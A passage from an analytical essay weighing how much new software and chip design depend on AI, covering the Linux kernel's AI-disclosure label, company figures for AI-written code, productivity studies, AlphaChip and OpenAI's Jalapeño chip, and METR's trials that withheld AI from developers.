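The Linux project tried to record AI's part directly. At a meeting in late 2025, its maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the written policy arrived with version 7.0. Contributors were to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" and naming the model to any patch that AI had helped with. In July, Brauner's patch *coding-assistants* (2026) shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", because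 he thought naming models gave their makers "free advertising".

The label did not work. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the 7.3 development cycle (about 10%) carried it. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors were using language models. One maintainer half-joked that a "Not-assisted-by" label would be more useful. The first figure counts changes and the second counts people, but a gap that large suggests that many contributors were leaving the label out. Some had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash.

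On 8 October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the label, and the section requiring it has since been removed from the kernel's documentation. Under the guidelines on tool-generated content, contributors should still explain in the patch's cover letter or description which tools they used and which parts the tools affected, and include the prompts if most of the code came from a few of them. This is meant to help reviewers, who have little time and may want to test such a patch harder or question its author more closely. Slashdot's headline, that maintainers can now submit AI-generated code "without declaring it", therefore overstates the change.

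The rules on responsibility have not changed. The Linux kernel documentation allows only a person to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. That person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Contributors must also be able to defend everything they submit, and maintainers may reject a patch without detailed review if its contributor can't. The unread login patch would break these rules, although a maintainer might struggle to prove that nobody had read it. A programmer who signed the patch would be accountable for it but would still not have chosen the thirty days.

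AI now also reviews code. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes how kernel developers now run several language models on each patch, partly to avoid mistaking a fault that one model invented for a real one. An agent may therefore write a patch that other models review before any maintainer looks at it.

Dropping the label has worried at least one critic on copyright grounds. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) points out that people who register a work with the Copyright Office have to separate the human parts from the AI parts. If nobody can tell them apart in Linux, the blogger argues, nobody can enforce its licence, which obliges companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code. This seems overstated for the kernel as a whole, because developers wrote millions of its lines before language models could help, and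 the project's public history shows when each line was added. The worry is more serious for new parts that agents write mostly on their own.

### Authorship and dependence come apart

Even a perfect record of who made each decision would leave open what people would lose without AI. Either kind of authorship can go with either degree of dependence:

| | Little loss without the AI | Large loss without the AI |
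|---|---|---|
| AI-authored | An agent writes a sign-up form that any web programmer could write in an afternoon | An agent writes and maintains the whole product of a firm that employs no programmers |
| AI-assisted | Autocomplete finishes the name of a variable | Engineers design a chip, and an AI tool points out one fault that all their tests had missed |

The chip engineers made every design decision, and the AI's contribution might take only one sentence to describe. But without it, they would have sent a faulty design to the factory, at great cost. If no other tool or person could have found the fault in time, the AI's help was irreplaceable, even though it was small.

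Counting the text that AI produces can overstate or understate its contribution. For example, a programmer who cannot use a keyboard may dictate a whole program to AI speech-recognition software. The software types every character but makes none of the decisions. The programmer still depends on it heavily, at least until someone else can do the typing.

Dependence changes over time, so a piece of work can also move between the table's columns, for instance if the firm with no programmers hires some. Its row stays the same because the agent will still have written the original code.

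## How much new software AI writes

The first premise of the argument is that AI takes part in making most new software and chips. For software, the best-known evidence is the share of new code that large companies credit to AI. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that AI generates 75% of Google's new code and that engineers approve this code. The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

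Figures from other companies are lower or harder to interpret. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites an April 2025 estimate by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce over 1,300 changes a week that contain no human-written code, but calculating their share would require the total number of weekly changes.

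### Lines, commits and contributions

Programmers save their work in commits, each a bundle of related changes with a short description. When the work is ready, they open a pull request so that colleagues can review it and merge it into the project's main code. A company can measure AI's share in characters, lines, commits or pull requests, and the results can differ widely. Suppose an AI agent opens two pull requests of 1,000 lines each, and programmers open eight of 50 lines each. AI has then written 20% of the pull requests and 83% of the lines.

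The choice of total matters just as much. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many characters of code at Google came from AI autocomplete over four weeks in March 2025. AI's share was 28.7% if the total included pasted text (apart from very long pastes), and 70.6% if it didn't. These percentages imply that out of every 100 characters, AI supplied about 29, programmers typed about 12, and about 59 were pasted. Either total is defensible, because pasting often just moves existing code around, but some pasted text is new, and some of it may have come from a chatbot in another window.

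Google Research's earlier post, *AI in software engineering at Google*, excluded pasted code from its calculation. Pichai's statement doesn't define the 75%, so it is unclear whether pasted code counts, or how Google classifies code that an agent wrote and an engineer then revised.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and other automatic tools generated some of the remaining lines. The September figure is for "contributions", which could mean lines, commits or something else, so part of the rise from 80% to 90% may come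 from a change in what the company counted.

All these measures credit AI with the text it produced, even if a programmer made every design decision.

### Estimates from surveys and public code

In surveys, people estimate the share themselves. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. On average, the 979 people who answered the question estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, and they expected 55% for 2026. Everyone in the survey had used AI at work in the past year, which probably raises the average.

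In another survey, for the software company New Relic, two-thirds of 200 American technology managers said that AI generated or significantly reworked between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. These managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for programming. As EconoTimes points out, averaging such figures with Google's would not give AI's share of code across the whole industry.

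Few respondents are likely to have measured how much AI contributes to their code. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, offers organisations a tool that calculates the percentage of committed lines that are AI-generated. Without a tool like this, a programmer has to guess from memory, and may be unsure what "significantly assisted" covers.

Outsiders can look for the traces that agents leave in public code, such as an agent's name on a commit. In the open-source projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers, the share of commits with such traces rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traces in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026 in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. The true shares must be higher, because a programmer who pastes in a chatbot's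 answer usually leaves no trace. The Linux project's experience suggests that many contributors don't label their use of AI even when the rules require it.

AI can write a larger share of code without greatly increasing the total. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues, based on commits from 170,000 developers, that AI was generating 29% to 30% of the new Python functions American contributors published by the end of 2024. Developers who adopted AI contributed only 3.6% more code per quarter.

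### A share of new code is not a share of all code

AI can write most of a company's new code for a year and still account for only about 7% of all its code, as in the earlier example of a codebase with 100 million lines. If that codebase keeps growing by 10% a year, with AI writing 75% of the new code (Google's percentage) and nobody deleting any, AI will have written 28% of the codebase after five years and more than half by the end of the twelfth.

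AI's share of a codebase rises faster if AI also makes the codebase grow faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. Even if AI had written all the additional lines, it would have written only 38% of the codebase. The real share could be lower, because people still wrote most of the company's code early in this period, or higher, because AI may also have replaced old lines with new ones.

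At Anthropic, AI's share of all code may now be almost as high as its share of new code. According to the company's filing, as quoted by Europa Press, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer adds as much code in one quarter as in eleven years at the 2024 rate, and Anthropic has only existed since 2021. Unless the company deletes most of the code it adds, Claude has probably written most of its codebase.

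### Code per engineer at Anthropic

The figure for the previous quarter was much lower. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The article's introduction compares the present with 2021–2025 instead, but output had already begun to climb in 2025, so 2024 is the cleaner baseline.)

If both figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, but they may not be comparable. The earlier figure is for code merged by a typical engineer, and the later one is for the average volume contributed. A few engineers who each run dozens of agents could raise the average enormously while the typical engineer's output changed much less.

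Anthropic itself wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, adds that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of research.

Anthropic's figures imply that most of Claude's code must be in addition to what people used to write, so writing 80% of the code doesn't mean that AI has taken over 80% of their former work. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, all written by hand. Eight times as much is 800 lines. If Claude wrote 80% of these, it wrote 640, and at most 100 of them could have replaced the engineer's old output. The remaining 160 lines are more than the engineer wrote before, though people may not have written all of them, given the gaps in Anthropic's records. One employee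 reported having written no code for about five months.

### From code to finished software

The surge in code extends well beyond Anthropic. GitHub, the website where most of the world's programmers store and share code, received about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic. These counts don't measure how much of the code becomes software that people can use.

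*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied records of who used its tools. For other companies' tools, the researchers looked for traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that programmers write for Claude Code.

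Simply comparing developers who use AI with those who don't would be misleading. People often try a new tool when they are busy, so their output might have risen anyway, and some apparent non-users are using AI privately. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Both had to be active on the matching date. The researchers then compared how each developer's weekly output changed from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. As a check, they applied the same method to two programming tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

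Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. With all three, the effect shrank at each step from lines of code to finished releases (versions packaged for people to use):

| Weekly output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
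| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, much of it still done by people. People have to check that the code is correct, decide whether it belongs in the product, and prepare the release. When code arrives faster but they have no more time for these jobs, most of the extra code is of little use.

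The model uses the same kind of formula as the economist's test for an essential input, with the output of the previous stage in place of AI and the work done at the present stage in place of labour. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If we assume for illustration that the two inputs start out equally important, doubling the code raises the output of the next stage by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. If the stage after that works the same way, the 26% gain raises its output by only 10%. A tool that speeds up reviewing or releasing will therefore raise final output more than one that speeds up typing by the same factor.

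The elasticity of 0.25 measures how poorly extra code makes up for a shortage of later work, such as reviewing. An elasticity below 1 normally makes an input essential, so code is essential in this model, but the estimate doesn't show that software needs AI, because the model allows programmers to write the code themselves in the first stage. The estimate is rough because it assumes that programmers don't use the time they save on writing to do more reviewing.

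These percentages are averages of each developer's own change, and less active developers gained more. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The 30% figure for releases covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. That excludes most of the sample, including anyone who used an agent to finish a first product, so the figure may be too low. The data cover only public projects, and everyone in the study adopted the tools by December 2025, before the strongest current agents were released.

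App stores provide a check that doesn't depend on GitHub. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because many of the new apps are poor or because good ones take longer to find an audience.

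### A company that doubled its pull requests

A study by He and colleagues used data from inside a company, which the GitHub study lacked. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

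The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so it is harder to tell how much of the doubling AI caused. When He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers who weren't using AI in the same months, their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two other methods gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods miss gains that grow with use.

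The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. Since most established companies have a lot of old code, and the company in the study gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

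Engineers did not undo a larger share of merged changes than before, which is the best evidence here that quality held up. It isn't conclusive, because people undo a change only if they notice a problem, and they were looking less closely. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became more likely to approve a change without commenting.

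Data from a wider group of companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* cites figures from Faros AI, which tracks the work of 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. The company that He and colleagues studied may be unusually well run, or its problems may take longer to appear.

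These results fit Demirer and colleagues' explanation, since reviewing is one of the later stages where human time runs short. *Comprehension Audits* also finds less review in the public projects of AI organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for pull requests with traces of AI and by 54% for the others.

### How far this supports the first premise

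The first premise holds for software at Google, Anthropic and the company that He and colleagues studied. It very probably holds for the whole industry if "takes part" means only that someone used AI along the way. He and colleagues cite a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. Nobody has shown that AI writes most new code everywhere, and evidence from beyond single companies varies widely. Traces of AI appear in 6.7% of commits in open-source projects, while most managers in the New Relic survey estimated AI's share of code at between 51% and 75%. Those managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for programming.

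These figures suggest where to look for dependence on AI, but only trials that withhold AI can show what would happen without it. Anthropic would need more than 45 times as many engineers to write by hand, at the 2024 rate, as much code as it added in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that lost its agents might be able to drop most of the extra code and still release nearly as much, because among the developers that Demirer and colleagues followed, 17 times as many lines of code produced only 1.3 times as many releases.

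The code already in use could be a bigger problem. By April 2026, about a third of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied had no human reviewer, and AI had written most of them. If the AI agents disappeared, programmers would have to maintain code that perhaps nobody at the company had read.

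## What AI does in chip design

The first premise covers chips as well as software, but chip companies have no simple unit, like a line of code, for measuring how much of a chip AI designed. Engineers use different kinds of AI at different stages, and some stages take far more work than others. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article written from an investor's point of view, puts the design cycle of a complex logic chip at about two years. Writing the hardware code (RTL design) and checking it (verification) can take 12 to 14 months of that. The article also cites a report by ChipAgents, a startup that sells chip-design agents. That report puts verification at about 60% of engineering time and RTL design at about 25%. AlphaChip, the best-known success of machine learning in chip design, belongs to the remaining 15%.

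### Architecture

Architects decide what a chip will contain, such as how many processor cores it will have and how much memory each core can reach quickly. They use conventional software to simulate possible chips running typical workloads and see how fast each would be. Machine learning can predict the result of a simulation from earlier ones, which lets architects compare more designs.

Language models have begun to propose designs themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes ArchAgent, a system that researchers at Berkeley built on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the system keeps the versions that score best. The researchers applied it to caches, which are small, fast memories that have to discard something when they are full. The rule for choosing what to discard affects the processor's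 speed. In two days ArchAgent found a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% on workloads from Google. On an older set of test programs, for which researchers had already tuned such rules heavily, it took 18 days to find a 0.9% improvement. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, said that people supplied the high-level ideas and the model did the finer development.

### Hardware code and logic synthesis

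Engineers have traditionally written RTL code by hand, though they reuse older blocks or buy them from other companies where they can. Conventional tools check the code for common mistakes and simulate what it does. Machine learning did little to help engineers write RTL until language models arrived.

Language models now draft RTL code, explain old code and turn informal instructions into something a design tool can use. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, told Tom's Hardware that engineers often describe the geometry of a chip's metal power network in ordinary language. Formalising that description used to take a couple of days and now takes a couple of hours, though a person still has to check the output. Language models have less training data for chip design than for ordinary programming because, as Huxiu points out, most real designs stay inside the companies that made them.

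Logic synthesis, which turns RTL code into logic gates, has been automatic for decades. The software translates the code into logical formulas, simplifies them, builds them out of standard cells, and then swaps cells for larger or smaller ones until signals arrive on time. Markov recalls that people once considered logic synthesis too abstract for a machine.

Chip designers use machine learning alongside synthesis software, or on small pieces of its output. For example, a learned search produced the arithmetic circuits in Nvidia's Hopper chips. Synopsys's DSO.ai chooses settings for synthesis and layout tools, runs the tools, and uses the results to choose the next settings. Synopsys reports that DSO.ai has more than tripled productivity and cut power use by up to 25% for some customers.

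An agent can also rewrite the RTL when the synthesis results are disappointing. But a design that looks better after synthesis may be no better once other software has placed the gates and drawn the wires. Huxiu reports that finding out can take days. By contrast, a coding agent fixing an ordinary program often learns within seconds whether its change worked.

### Placement and routing

Layout software positions millions of standard cells and macros, which are much larger ready-made blocks, mostly memories. It then connects everything with wires. One classic method, simulated annealing, moves blocks at random and keeps the moves that shorten the wires. Early on it also accepts some moves that lengthen them, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. Newer programs treat wires roughly as springs that pull connected cells together, while another force pushes crowded cells apart.

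These methods work very well for tiny cells, but for a long time engineers still placed many macros by hand. This is the job that Google's AlphaChip took on. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2021, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices lead to a high score. The method treats placement as a game with one move per macro:

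1. Other software divides the chip area into a grid and gathers the standard cells into a few thousand clusters. The macros wait in a queue, with the largest first.
2. Before each move, the program receives the *state*: which blocks connect to which, how big they are, where the earlier macros went, and which macro comes next. A neural network condenses this into a list of numbers.
3. The *action* is to choose a grid square for the next macro. The program rules out squares where the macro would not fit.
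4. After the last macro, a conventional spring-like method places the clusters of standard cells.
5. Only then does the program receive its *reward*, and it adjusts the network so that choices leading to higher rewards become more likely. Then it plays again, thousands of times.

The reward is

R = −W − λC − γD

where W is the estimated length of the wires, C is congestion (how badly wires compete for the same space), D is how tightly the blocks are packed, and λ and γ are weights that the engineers choose. To estimate the length of a connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around everything it joins and adds the width to the height. If three blocks fit inside a rectangle three squares wide and four high, the estimate is seven. This is crude, but a full calculation of timing and power can take hours, and the program needs an answer after every game.

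Training the network from scratch for each chip would be slow, so the researchers *pre-trained* it on 20 blocks from earlier versions of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and then trained it further on the new block. Pre-training on more blocks gave better placements. The researchers reported that in under six hours the method produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers in power use, speed and area.

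### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics accused the researchers of comparing AlphaChip with weak alternatives. Inside Google, a group that included Satrajit Chatterjee wrote *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, which found that simulated annealing could do better. Google declined to publish it, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and later dismissed Chatterjee, who sued. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego reported similar findings in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In most of their tests, simulated annealing or a commercial tool beat their version of Google's method. Also in 2023, Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written for *Nature* when the original paper came out.

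The other main criticism was that outsiders could not reproduce the result. Google kept the TPU blocks secret, and the San Diego researchers had to reconstruct parts of the method that it had not released. They also found that Google's code grouped the standard cells using positions from an earlier layout made by a commercial tool, which the paper had not made clear. Markov set out many of these objections in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. He works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

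Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They pointed out that the San Diego team had not pre-trained the network, had used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience and half as many GPUs, and had stopped training too early. The test chips also used older manufacturing technology. They said that AlphaChip did just as well without the commercial tool's positions. *Nature* investigated, published an addendum with more detail on the method in 2024, and let the paper stand.

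The reply on pre-training is sound, because a method that learns from earlier chips should not be judged by a version that was not trained on any. But it does not show whether AlphaChip beats the best conventional software given the same time and computing power, which is the comparison that matters for judging dependence on AI.

Google's continued use of the method is better evidence than the 2021 paper that it works. According to Google DeepMind's 2024 post *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one TPU chip, 15 in the next and 25 in a third, called Trillium. Its wires were 3.2% shorter than the human team's in the first chip and 6.2% shorter in Trillium. These are the company's own figures, and the comparison is again with people. They suggest that without AlphaChip, Google's chips would have had slightly longer wires and taken some weeks longer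 to design.

Mirhoseini and Goldie have since left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate much more of chip design. Investors valued it at $4 billion in January 2026, according to Huxiu.

### Verification

Verification engineers check that the design meets its specification. They feed inputs into a simulation of the chip, compare the outputs with the correct ones, and track coverage, the share of relevant situations the tests have reached. Formal tools can also prove that a circuit has a certain property for every possible input. Machine learning helps choose the next tests and group failures that probably have the same cause.

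The slow part for people is reading the logs, working out why a test failed, changing something and running it again. This work also suits language-model agents. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, describing how his engineers start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, signal timing and chip area. In his description, the agents read the logs, look for the fault and adjust the design tools' settings.

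Companies that sell such agents report large gains. Synopsys (2026) reports that a debugging system it developed with Microsoft shortened the work cycle at AMD by up to 40% in initial results. A later Synopsys release, reprinted by Design and Reuse as *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, lists customer results that include "up to 50x faster verification closure" and a 30% rise in productivity. The 50x and 30% figures can both be true only if the 50x speedup applies to a small part of the work or to a different customer. If verification takes 60% of engineering time and all of it became 50 times faster, the same engineers could finish about 2.4 times as many chips, a gain of 140%.

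### Release to the factory

Conventional software runs the signoff checks before tape-out, the step when a company sends a design to the factory. Other software then prepares the reticles, distorting the shapes on them so that they print correctly on the silicon despite the blurring of the light. Machine learning can predict this blurring faster than a full simulation can. Intel also uses machine learning after manufacture to find out why some chips fail, according to Communications of the ACM.

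Synopsys now lists reticle preparation among the jobs its agents can do. Conventional tools still handle signoff, which is sensible because a faulty chip is expensive.

### The agents of 2026

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together receive more than 90% of the world's spending on chip-design software, and all three launched new agents in 2026. In June, Cadence announced an agent that combines its existing tools with Nvidia's language models, according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). Synopsys followed with seven specialised agents, which it planned to make generally available by the end of the year (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026). Siemens had opened its verification tools to general coding agents such as Claude Code in February. It also claims to have made library characterisation,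 which measures how each standard cell behaves under different conditions, more than ten times faster (Futurum Group, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*).

"Autonomous" here means that an agent can work for a long time without a person. Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the agents still "all answer to older tools".

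OpenAI has some of the world's strongest models, but it also chose to license Synopsys's conventional chip design software instead of having a model replace it. On 30 September, Synopsys (2026) announced that the two companies would develop a model called GPT-Synopsys over several years. According to 杨 (2026), an engineer will give it a goal, and agents will run Synopsys's tools, interpret the results, change the design and try again until they have a checked result for the engineer to review. The companies will share the revenue.

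It is hard to tell how widely chip companies use these agents for real work. ChipAgents says that over 120 semiconductor companies have deployed its product, but many of those deployments could be trials. According to Huxiu, in a typical trial, fewer than ten people share four or five licences for a year or more before the customer decides whether to expand. None of the published speed-ups comes from an experiment in which similar teams designed the same chip with and without agents.

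### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

The most impressive example so far is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run finished AI models for its users. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. The company believes this is the fastest development cycle for an advanced high-performance chip.

The nine months don't cover the whole project. At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI's engineers counted them from the first RTL, and dated the architectural concept to late 2024, as ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports. The analysts Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first team to tape-out. Put together, these accounts give the following timeline:

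| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring and design work |
| Late 2024 | Engineers settle on an architectural concept |
| About February 2025 | Engineers write the first RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| Mid-2026 | Sample chips run AI models in the lab |
| End of 2026 | First small deployment planned |
| 2027 | Production grows, mostly late in the year |

The June announcement's claim that the chip went "from design to production in nine months" is wrong on any reading of this timeline. Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out, and Futurum Group considers 18 to 24 months fast for a chip of this class. That is remarkable, especially for a company's first chip, but the time saved is less than the nine-month figure suggests.

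AI was also only one of the reasons for the speed. OpenAI also credits the close work between its hardware and software engineers, and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Futurum Group adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging that such chips need, and expects the schedule to lengthen towards the norm if any of these advantages is missing. (Futurum advises many technology companies, so it is not disinterested either.) Nobody has designed Jalapeño without AI for comparison, so it is impossible to say how many of the saved months were due to AI. A second-generation chip, already in development, will help show whether the first was a one-off.

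OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic, by 10% and the area of another type of arithmetic unit by 8%, compared with OpenAI's own initial versions. Those initial versions may have been easy to improve on, so the figures raise the same question about baselines as AlphaChip did.

The performance of the finished chip is better documented. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems it was compared with, at peak output on three public models. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, but they did not run the full set, and OpenAI supplied the numbers. They thought Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be a fairer comparison, and found Jalapeño ahead of Rubin per unit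 of power as well. But these tests measure the whole design, including decisions that people made and the chip's newer type of memory, so they can't show how good the chip would have been without AI.

Jalapeño is a concrete case of the argument's third premise, since OpenAI's models helped design a chip that will run OpenAI's models. The models also wrote some of the chip's low-level programs, which ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' versions on selected parts of one model. However, the loop is incomplete because Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out, and OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia for that.

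### When Washington cut off the software

In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to customers in China. Synopsys told its staff there to stop sales and services. In early July the department lifted the restriction as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its export controls on rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need.

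Five weeks is too short to reveal the full loss, because chip projects last many months and Chinese companies could probably keep using software they had already installed until their licences expired. But that September, Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new designs in China. Both governments also considered the software valuable enough to trade for rare earths. China has its own suppliers of EDA tools. In 2025 their tools could not replace the American ones at every stage of designing an advanced chip, but they might over ten years, with enough money and a strong reason to try.

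The episode shows little about dependence on AI. The restriction covered the conventional programs and the machine-learning features together, so nobody can tell what losing only the machine-learning features would have done. Language models are easier to separate out, because Chinese companies had good ones of their own throughout the five weeks and still needed American design software. If anything, this suggests that a chip designer in 2025 would have given up the language model long before the simulator.

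### Could today's chips exist without AI?

Markov argues that EDA "has always been a type of AI", because it automates what people used to do. The strong claim is true in that broad sense of AI, and a country that lost access to EDA software would need years to replace it.

The claim is much weaker for machine learning applied to single tasks. AlphaChip and DSO.ai, like the Hopper circuits, brought useful gains, but the job could also be done by hand or with conventional software.

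Even Jalapeño supports only the weak claim for language-model agents. Without them, OpenAI might have had to tape out later or accept arithmetic units about a tenth larger. Engineers began designing most chips now on sale before agents could do much useful work. The next generation may be different, because companies are starting to plan schedules and teams assuming that hundreds of agents will work overnight. A company that has promised customers a chip in twelve months and hired engineers for that schedule would be in trouble if the agents disappeared in month six, even though a larger team could have designed the same chip without them in two years.

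## What happens when AI tools are taken away

The most direct way to measure dependence on AI is to withhold it from some of the work and see what changes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind at METR, the AI evaluator. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes, that they already wanted to do in large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the average task took two hours. A random draw with even odds decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the draw, AI couldn't appear to help merely by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

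When the developers could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, although the developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. If the 19% figure is right, taking AI away would have saved them about 16% of their time.

The trial is now dated. It tested tools from the first half of 2025 on developers who knew their code unusually well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. But the developers were wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down, and that still matters because much of the case for dependence rests on what people say they couldn't do without.

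### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the result. More developers than before declined to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

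METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (plausible range 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change.

The missing tasks probably make AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves out the two tasks that AI shortens most, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. The measured saving also shrinks if the developers who gain most from AI decline to take part. METR therefore thinks its estimates are too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it can't say by how much.

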